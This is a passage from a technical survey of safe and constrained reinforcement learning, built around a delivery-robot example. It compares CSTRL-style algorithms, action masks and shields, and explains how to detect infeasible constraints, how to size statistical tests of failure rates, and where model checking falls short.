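More planning shrinks only the terms with $K$, so it can't make up for missing data. PF-CSTRL's main term in $T$ is larger than CSTRL's by a factor of about $H\sqrt{|S|}$. In the example with 100 states and 10 steps, that factor is 100, so PF-CSTRL needs 10,000 times as many episodes to reach the same bound. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't show how the algorithms would compare on a real task. Of the two, only PF-CSTRL can trace a whole feasible front from one period of exploration.

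### If the safe policy or its costs are unknown

If an operator has a cautious policy but does not know exactly how often it fails, the robot first repeats this policy until the data shows a clear margin below the limit. With a true margin of 0.1 on a single-step limit, a million planned episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes at most about 14,600 episodes. The robot stays within the limit throughout, and $\phi$ at most quadruples.

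If the operator has no safe policy at all, the robot has to find one, and it may break the limits in the meantime. Li and colleagues set this up as a contest in which one algorithm keeps shifting attention to the constraints with the least room to spare while another adjusts the policy to lower their costs. The contest ends after a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^4|S|^2|A| + n d^2}{\varrho^2},$$

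up to logarithms, where $n$ is the number of constraints and $\varrho$ is the largest margin by which any policy satisfies all of them. Each of these episodes exceeds a limit by at most $d$, and later ones don't exceed it at all.

The paper calls the total violation constant because it doesn't grow with $T$, but in the same small example with $\varrho = 0.1$, the expression is about 40 billion episodes.

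All these versions assume the Slater condition, so none of them covers a limit of zero, such as a requirement that a robot never miss a delivery.

### Removing actions before the learner chooses

The simplest alternative is an *action mask*, a list of the actions that the learner may choose in each state. Game programs use masks to rule out illegal moves. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2020 showing that policy gradient methods still converge with a mask. It also points out that checking whether an action is permissible can take a lot of computation. In civil engineering, for example, an action may be a change to a design, and only extensive simulations can show whether the new design meets the requirements.

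A mask enforces whatever list the designer supplies, so a short-sighted list gives short-sighted protection. Suppose a robot drives towards a cliff. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it, and it then moves that many squares. A mask that blocks only moves over the edge fails as follows:

| Free squares ahead | Current speed | New speeds that don't go over the edge now | New speeds from which the robot can still stop |
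|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | None |
| 0 | 2 | None | None |

The mistake happens in the first row, when the robot accelerates to a speed of 3. It is then two squares from the edge but needs three to stop, even if it brakes as hard as it can. By the time the mask has an action to block, no action can keep the robot from going over the edge.

The designer finds the correct rule by working backwards, first marking the states in which every action goes over the edge. The designer then marks the states in which every action leads over the edge or to a marked state, repeating this second step until no new states are marked. The unmarked states are the viability kernel. In this example, a new speed of $v$ is safe only if $v(v+1)/2$ squares are free, so a speed of 3 requires six free squares.

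*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) automated this calculation for reinforcement learning. The method computes a *shield* by solving a game between the robot and its surroundings, in which the surroundings may do anything the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the robot can then stay safe whatever the surroundings do. It either gives the learner a list of permitted actions, like a mask, or replaces an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. If it replaces actions, the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay on after training.

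The shield's model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In one example, a controller has to save energy while keeping a 100-litre water tank from overflowing or running dry. The valve adds up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres, before the tank is close to overflowing. The model leaves out how energy use depends on the water level, which is unknown at first and which the controller learns by trial and error.

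#### Results with shields

Shields often speed up learning as well, because the learner spends no training time on violations. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block. With a shield, which took two seconds to compute, the car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. On a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, a learner given large penalties instead of a shield never matched the shielded learner's reward. On the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation but did not change the score.

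Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields that allow a little risk. The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold, where risk is the probability of eventually failing if the robot takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. On a path beside lava, where the robot slipped sideways with probability 0.1, it earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The unshielded robot also earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In a second task, a robot had to get past a patrolling opponent. With a threshold of zero, it quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded robot was caught more and more often. The results are averages over five runs on small grids, and the software can so far handle only small models.

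If no action meets the threshold, this shield permits the least risky ones. That is sensible when the robot is already in danger, but the robot can break its limit even while the shield is active.

### Why a threshold on each action doesn't limit the total risk

A threshold shield also fails on the two-leg delivery task that TLQ failed on. Taking the short route on either leg has a 10 per cent risk of failure if the robot avoids risk afterwards, so a shield with a 10 per cent threshold permits the short route on both legs. A robot that takes both short routes fails in 19 per cent of episodes.

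*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem has no perfect solution. Suppose the robot arrives at one of two junctions with equal probability. Each has a safe road and a shortcut that always fails, and the limit on failures is 50 per cent. Taking the shortcut at only one junction is feasible, but taking it at both is not. If the shield blocks the shortcut at the first junction, it interferes with the feasible policy that takes the shortcut only there. If it allows that shortcut, it must block the one at the second junction, which interferes with the feasible policy that takes only the second shortcut. The shield can't avoid this because it has information only about the junction the robot has reached, and whether it should block the shortcut depends on what the robot would have done at the other.

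They prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small task in which no shield can both keep every policy feasible and leave every feasible policy unchanged. At a limit of zero, which CSTRL excludes, the original kind of shield does both.

For other limits, Heck and colleagues build shields that at first permit only the safest actions. The researchers add other actions one at a time, and only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The shield may change only between episodes. If it changed during one, it could permit the shortcut at whichever junction the robot reached, and the robot would always fail. These shields keep the overall risk within the limit, but they may need a lot of data before they permit many actions.

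*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds safety information to the state. For finite models, this guarantees that the robot stays within a risk limit during and after learning, and still lets it find the best feasible policy. The method also requires knowing the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

### A shield can keep the robot safe at home

A shield that prevents a delivery robot from hitting anything will not intervene if the robot never leaves home. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded task is an ordinary decision process, so standard learning algorithms converge as usual. If the only objectives are to minimize energy use and wear, these algorithms converge to a policy of staying home.

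Some shields also block actions that would make the goal unreachable. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes such a shield and acknowledges that it keeps the goal achievable but does not force the agent to reach it. The same gap let a TLQ robot push against a wall forever.

A deadline lets the shield enforce arrival, because it can treat late arrival as a failure. Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps, the detour takes 10 and the deadline is 20 steps. The robot can wait for up to 10 steps and still choose either route. After 14 steps of waiting, the shield allows only setting off on the direct route. The robot always arrives on time if the model is right and some policy can meet the deadline whatever happens.

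If the robot has no deadline for reaching its goal, no finite delay proves that it will never arrive, so there is no particular moment at which a shield must intervene. *Follow the STARs* (2025) gives this as one reason why earlier shields mostly did not enforce such goals. It presents a shield that does, with an adjustable balance between pursuing the goal urgently and following the learned policy.

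#### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only while the assumptions in its model are true. In one example from Georgescu and colleagues, a controller must run a mine's pump when the water is high and switch it off when there is methane, which could explode. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

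The system detects the broken assumption, pauses the learner and computes a new shield from a corrected model. If no shield can satisfy the original rules under the new model, it weakens the rules. That keeps the pump working, but a rule that software can weaken by itself is no longer a hard constraint. An operator who wants a hard constraint would need the system to stop and ask before weakening a rule.

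### Shields with several objectives

Shielding fits multiobjective learning well when the limit is zero. A shield that blocks only the actions it must leaves every feasible policy available, so the ordinary Pareto front of the shielded task is the feasible front of the original task. Any of the earlier multiobjective algorithms can search for it. This avoids the loss that comes from filtering a finished front, because the shield removes infeasible policies before the learner compares any policies.

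*Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) gives a small example with a known model. The objectives are the probabilities of reaching two goals, and a rule must hold on every trajectory. The algorithm removes transitions to a state from which no policy can guarantee the rule. The Pareto front then runs only from (1/3, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). The second point is now a corner of the front, whereas before it lay partway along an edge.

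An overcautious shield shortens the front too far. If its model wrongly treats the detour as unsafe, the operator sees only the direct route.

An operator with a complete model may not need a learner. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) showed how to approximate the trade-offs between the probabilities of meeting several requirements in time polynomial in the size of the model. A shield is more useful when the operator can describe what is dangerous but not how much energy each route uses.

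### What each method must know in advance

| Method | Needed before training | Failures during training | Works with a limit of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTRL and PF-CSTRL | A strictly feasible policy | Within the limit on average | No |
| The same without a known safe policy | That a strictly feasible policy exists | Above the limit at first, by a bounded total | No |
| Action mask | The permitted actions in every state | None, if the mask looks far enough ahead | Yes |
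| Shield with zero tolerance | Every outcome that could affect safety | None, if the model is right | Yes |
| Shield with a threshold per action | The probabilities of those outcomes | Possibly above the overall limit | Yes |
| Shield built up between episodes | The probabilities of those outcomes | Within the limit on average | Yes |

A cautious policy is often easier to supply than a model. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, a rule-based driving controller that keeps to strict speed limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that shields usually depend on a model of the dynamics, a predefined safe set or an outside supervisor. It suggests using a shield early in training and gradually removing it as the policy becomes safe, but this also removes the guarantee.

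An operator with both kinds of knowledge could combine the methods. A shield could rule out collisions and late arrivals on every trip, while CSTRL kept the average repair bill within a budget. The known safe policy would then only need to stay under the budget by some margin, because the shield would handle the conditions that allow no margin.

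## How can one tell whether a feasible policy exists and has been found?

A training run can go wrong in three ways. The robot may miss deliveries because no feasible policy exists, for example if its battery is too small for any route. It may miss them because a feasible policy exists but training hasn't found it yet. Or it may arrive in every test and then fail once in 50 trips on the road, which means the operator has accepted an infeasible policy. The first problem calls for a bigger battery or a weaker requirement, the second for more training, and the third for more testing.

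Finding one policy that meets the constraint proves that a feasible policy exists, so it makes sense to train first for the constraint alone, ignoring energy and wear. If the robot then arrives reliably, the remaining problem is to find a feasible policy that uses less energy and causes less wear. If it doesn't, the failure doesn't show whether no feasible policy exists or the learner is slow to find one.

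### Why failed training proves little

Tercan and Prabhu ran into this problem when they looked for the largest set of ranked constraints that a policy can satisfy together. They call it "very hard if not impossible" to know whether a subproblem has no solution or is just taking too long to learn.

Suppose the only way to the depot is through a gate that opens with probability $p$ each time the robot pushes it. If $p = 0$, no policy reaches the depot. If $p$ is one in a million, a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get there eventually. But after 100,000 pushes, there is a 90 per cent chance that the gate has never opened, in which case the robot's data is the same as if $p = 0$.

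Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved a general version of this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Without extra information about the environment, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after finitely many interactions for conditions such as "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter the trap". In their example, one action occasionally leads to the goal and another occasionally leads to a trap, and the robot doesn't know which is which. It can only guess until it sees one of these rare transitions, and for any fixed number of interactions, it will probably see neither if their probability $p$ is small enough.

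A deadline removes the difficulty. The same paper proves that a condition is learnable if it is decided within a known number of steps. If the robot has 1,000 steps to get through the gate and $p$ is one in a million, its chance of getting through is at most 0.1 per cent, so treating the gate as permanently shut makes almost no difference.

The operator can instead supply the missing information. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes earlier methods that use either a list of the possible transitions or the smallest nonzero transition probability. If the operator knows that $p$ is either zero or at least 0.01, then 299 failed pushes rule out a working gate with 95 per cent confidence.

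#### Problems that are nearly infeasible

Limits on expected cost over a fixed number of steps are learnable, but the data needed depends on how much room the constraint leaves. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares two standards for a finite model with episodes of $H$ steps. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by a small $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes is of order

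$$\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{|S||A|H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

if it must meet the limit exactly. Here $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy meets the limit. With 100 steps and a margin of 1, the second figure is 10,000 times the first, and halving the margin quadruples it again. Several constraints make the gap wider. In the bounds of *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, going from two constraints to four doubles the data needed under the looser standard and multiplies it by eight under the stricter one.

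A learner on a barely feasible task can therefore look for a long time like a learner on an impossible one.

#### What a rising multiplier means

In algorithms that use Lagrange multipliers, a multiplier that keeps growing may mean that no feasible policy exists, because the optimal multiplier of an infeasible problem is infinite (*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, 2019). But the multiplier also grows while a slow learner is still violating a constraint that it could meet.

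The Slater condition bounds the multiplier, which makes the warning more precise. Suppose energy costs lie between 0 and 8, and the operator believes that some policy keeps missed deliveries 0.1 below the limit. If so, the optimal multiplier is at most $8/0.1 = 80$, and above 80 the best policy for the penalised reward is always feasible. If the multiplier has reached 100 and the robot still misses too many deliveries, either no policy has that margin or the learner isn't finding the best policy for its current reward. In either case, raising the penalty further won't help.

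### Feasible from which state, and for which policy?

Yang and colleagues distinguish infeasible states from infeasible policies and argue that feasibility also depends on the constraint. In their emergency-braking task, the car can decelerate by at most 10 m/s², so at a speed of $v$ m/s it can stop before reaching an obstacle only if the obstacle is at least about $v^2/20$ metres away. At 10 m/s, that distance is 5 metres.

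The constraint in training can differ from the real one, which is never to hit the obstacle. One of their training constraints checks only that the car won't hit the obstacle within the next two steps of 0.1 seconds. Another requires a distance of at least $0.5v^2$. At 10 m/s, these rules and two braking policies give:

| Distance | Brakes at 10 m/s² | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Passes the two-step check | Passes the $0.5v^2$ rule |
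|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | Crashes | Crashes | Yes | No |
| 8 m | Stops | Crashes | Yes | No |
| 12 m | Stops | Stops | Yes | No |

At 8 metres, the state is feasible, but the harder-braking policy is the only feasible one. At 4 metres, no policy can avoid the obstacle. The two-step check misses this and reports a problem only when the car is about to hit the obstacle. The $0.5v^2$ rule makes the opposite mistake. It requires 50 metres, so it rejects states from which even gentle braking would work. An operator who gets an "infeasible" verdict should therefore check whether it comes from the task or from a cautious rule added for training.

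Yang and colleagues call a state *initially feasible* if some policy can satisfy the training constraint from there. It is *endlessly feasible* if this stays true at every later step, whichever permitted policy the car follows. A good training constraint makes the two sets of states the same, so if the car can satisfy the constraint now, it can stay safe.

They also tracked a neural network policy during training. After 10 iterations, it kept the car safe when starting from only a small set of states, and it crashed from many states where the car was moving fast. After 10,000 iterations, the set was close to the largest that any policy could achieve. They could calculate the largest set by hand for this task, so the gap showed how much the policy had left to learn. On most tasks, nobody knows the largest set. Yang and colleagues describe finding it as an open problem, because the exact methods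 don't scale to many variables and the neural network versions often lack guarantees.

### Detecting infeasibility with a model

If the operator has the transition probabilities, a planner can determine whether a feasible policy exists. The algorithm in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024), for example, computes the lowest cost at which a policy can achieve each possible value. It outputs "infeasible" only if all these costs exceed the budget, which provably happens only when no feasible policy exists.

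A finding that no feasible policy exists covers only the policies that the planner considers. Suppose a delivery robot may use at most 5.5 units of energy and cause at most 4.5 units of wear on average. The direct route uses 4 units of energy but causes 6 units of wear, and the detour causes 3 units of wear but uses 7 units of energy. Neither route is feasible alone, but choosing between them with a fair coin meets both limits exactly.

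The algorithm in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) also finds how to relax an infeasible problem. It alternates between the set of occupancy measures that some policy can produce and the set of those that satisfy the constraints. If the sets don't overlap, the change from one iteration to the next converges to a fixed vector. This vector is the smallest shift of the constraints that would make them achievable, so the designer can use it to see which limits to loosen and by how much. For linear constraints, the algorithm also converges to the best policy for the loosened problem.

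The policy that violates the constraints least may be of no use. Grontas and colleagues tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid with 45 obstacles, where 5 per cent of moves went in a random direction. One constraint limited the discounted probability of a collision and another limited the discounted time before arrival. The problem was feasible with a collision limit of 0.0002 but not with 0.00002. Under the stricter limit, the agent avoided obstacles and headed for the destination only if it happened to end up nearby. When they also tightened the limit on time, the agent randomly chose between a route that was too dangerous and wandering around a safe part of the grid. The algorithm minimised a distance between occupancy measures, and a policy that is close to feasible by that measure may not come close to completing the task.

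### When the constraints conflict

An operator who learns that the constraints conflict has to give up at least one of them. If the constraints have an order of importance, Tercan and Prabhu suggest starting with the most important one and adding the others in order until the problem becomes infeasible. With eight constraints, this takes up to eight training runs. A binary search takes at most four. It starts with the first four constraints, then tries the first six if those four are feasible together, or the first two if they are not. This works because adding a constraint never makes an infeasible problem feasible.

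Both searches rely on each run to determine correctly whether its constraints can be satisfied together. If the first run in the halving search stops before satisfying four constraints that a longer run would have satisfied, the search never tests more than three. Adding constraints one at a time is slower, but each run can start from a policy that already meets the earlier constraints.

*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) builds the priority ordering of constraints into a planner called TierCEM. The planner samples many possible plans and discards those that break the most important constraint, then those that break the next, and so on. If a constraint eliminates every remaining plan, TierCEM keeps the plans from the previous step that violate that constraint least. It then samples new plans around those it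 kept.

In one test, a lane led to the goal through a forbidden region, so the agent had to leave the lane, enter the region or stay where it was. The researchers ranked reaching the goal first and tried both orders for the other two constraints, with 20 runs each:

| Method | Reached the goal | Runs that broke the higher-ranked of the two | Runs that broke the lower-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | 40 of 40 | 0 | 40 |
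| Feasibility first, no ranking | 0 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties with equal weights | 40 of 40 | 31 | 32 |

Under the feasibility-first method, the agent stood still in every run because doing so satisfied both spatial constraints. Under TierCEM, the agent could also stand still when the goal ranked last. Penalties with separately tuned weights matched TierCEM's results, but reversing the ranking required reversing the weights.

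TierCEM relaxes a constraint when none of its sampled plans satisfies it, which may happen even though a suitable plan exists. In a second task, pushing a block to a target, TierCEM broke the lower-ranked of two spatial constraints. The feasibility-first method satisfied both with about the same final error as TierCEM, so the task didn't require any relaxation. If the constraints are hard, the operator should see which one the planner relaxed and by how much before the robot moves.

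If there is only one requirement and no policy can meet it from some states, the policy can maximise the probability of success there, as Pan and colleagues require. Suppose the operator requires a 99.95 per cent chance of arrival, but the most reliable route, the long detour, achieves only 99.9 per cent. The robot then takes the detour as a sensible fallback, but its policy is still infeasible.

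The operator also has to check the policy from the states where the robot will start. Pan and colleagues call a policy feasible if it reaches the required level from at least one state, so any policy qualifies if the states include one in which the robot is already at the goal.

### Checking a policy with test episodes

Once training has produced a candidate, the usual check is to run it and count failures. A policy that fails with probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent episodes without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test:

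$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean episodes | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A hundred failure-free episodes are therefore compatible with a robot that fails on one trip in 34. The test Tercan and Prabhu used, 90 successes in 100 episodes, is compatible with a failure rate of about 16 per cent. No number of failure-free episodes can show that the rate is exactly zero.

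Good policies often fail strict tests. A policy that fails in 0.5 per cent of episodes meets a 1 per cent limit, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure. For the same limit, the operator can instead plan a test of about 470 episodes that allows one failure, but must choose the length and the number of permitted failures in advance. Repeating the short test until a run has no failures would eventually pass a policy that fails 1 per cent of the time, after about 20 attempts on average.

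#### Testing a whole front

The same thing happens when the operator tests many policies once each. If 20 policies each fail in 1 per cent of episodes, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them passes a 299-episode test. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error among the policies, so each must pass at a level of $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. This takes 597 clean episodes per policy, or about 12,000 in total. The operator can then choose any policy that passed, because all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95 per cent confidence.

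The bounds also cover random choices between these policies, since a mixture can't fail more often than its worst member. But they don't cover new policies, so if a single network takes the operator's weights as an input, testing it at 20 settings doesn't bound its failure rate at the settings in between.

#### What the episodes have to represent

The bound applies to a fixed policy and to the mix of starting states in the test. A robot that always fails from one loading bay, and starts there on 0.5 per cent of trips, still has a 22 per cent chance of passing the 299-episode test. If the requirement applies to every bay, each bay needs its own test, and each test counts separately in the correction. Episodes that the operator has already used to choose between policies don't count towards the test, because the chosen policy may have done well in them by chance.

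Checking a limit on average cost takes more data. If the cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 0.07 after 300 episodes. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 15,000 episodes. If costs vary little, a bound that takes the variation into account gives a smaller margin.

### What exact checking adds

*Model checking* calculates the probability of success instead of estimating it. For a fixed policy in a finite model, the probability $q(s)$ of reaching the goal safely from state $s$ is 1 in the goal, 0 in unsafe states, and elsewhere satisfies

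$$q(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, q(s').$$

The checker takes the smallest nonnegative solution. If a robot stays put, its equation reduces to $q(s) = q(s)$, which any number satisfies, and taking the smallest gives the correct answer, zero.

If the model checker replaces the average over the policy's actions with the best action, it computes the highest probability any policy can achieve. If that is below the requirement, no feasible policy exists, so model checking can detect an impossible task as well as a policy that only looks feasible. It can also verify that a policy never enters an unsafe state, which requires only a list of the possible transitions, without their probabilities.

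A strict guarantee requires a complete model with a manageable number of states. Ten variables with 20 levels each already produce about 10 trillion states. Learned probability certificates avoid listing the states but do not provide a strict guarantee.

Model checking is also only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. Suppose a delivery has two legs, and the operator estimates that the robot completes each with probability 0.95. The model gives an arrival rate of 90.25 per cent, which meets a 90 per cent requirement. If the true figure for each leg is 0.94, the actual rate is 88.4 per cent, which is below the requirement.

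One way to tell is to check every plausible model. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, did this for blood pressure treatment. They looked for sets of treatments from which doctors and patients could choose freely at every visit while losing at most 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years compared with the best treatment plan. Among about 32 million US adults with several admissible treatments, they could certify alternatives for 93.6 per cent under every plausible forecast of blood pressure and cholesterol. When they ignored forecast uncertainty while constructing the sets, they could do so for 0.2 per cent.

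A requirement that depends on the best plan is unusually hard to check, because the best plan changes with the model. For one such requirement, Song and Marrero prove that finding a model that violates it is NP-hard even for a single policy, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. A fixed requirement, such as arriving 99 per cent of the time, is easier to check. If each transition probability has its own range, robust dynamic programming can find the worst case directly.

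### Wrong constraints and changed conditions

Testing and model checking both check the feasibility condition as written, so they can miss an error in the condition itself. Suppose the designer defines arrival as coming within 5 metres of the depot, and the robot learns to stop on the wrong side of the fence. It will pass 3,000 test episodes, and a model checker will prove that it arrives with probability 1. To find this kind of error, someone has to watch some of the successful episodes, or label a set of trajectories by hand and compare the labels with the formal condition.

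A test also measures the failure rate only under the conditions tested. Testing the robot 300 times on dry roads doesn't show how often it fails on ice. If there is ice on one day in ten and the robot fails half its deliveries on those days, ice alone would make it miss 5 per cent of its deliveries, even if it had passed all 300 tests. Likewise, tests in a simulator measure the failure rate only in the simulator. After deployment, the operator can keep counting failures and watch for conditions that the tests or the model left out. A new tyre, a new route or further training calls for a new test.
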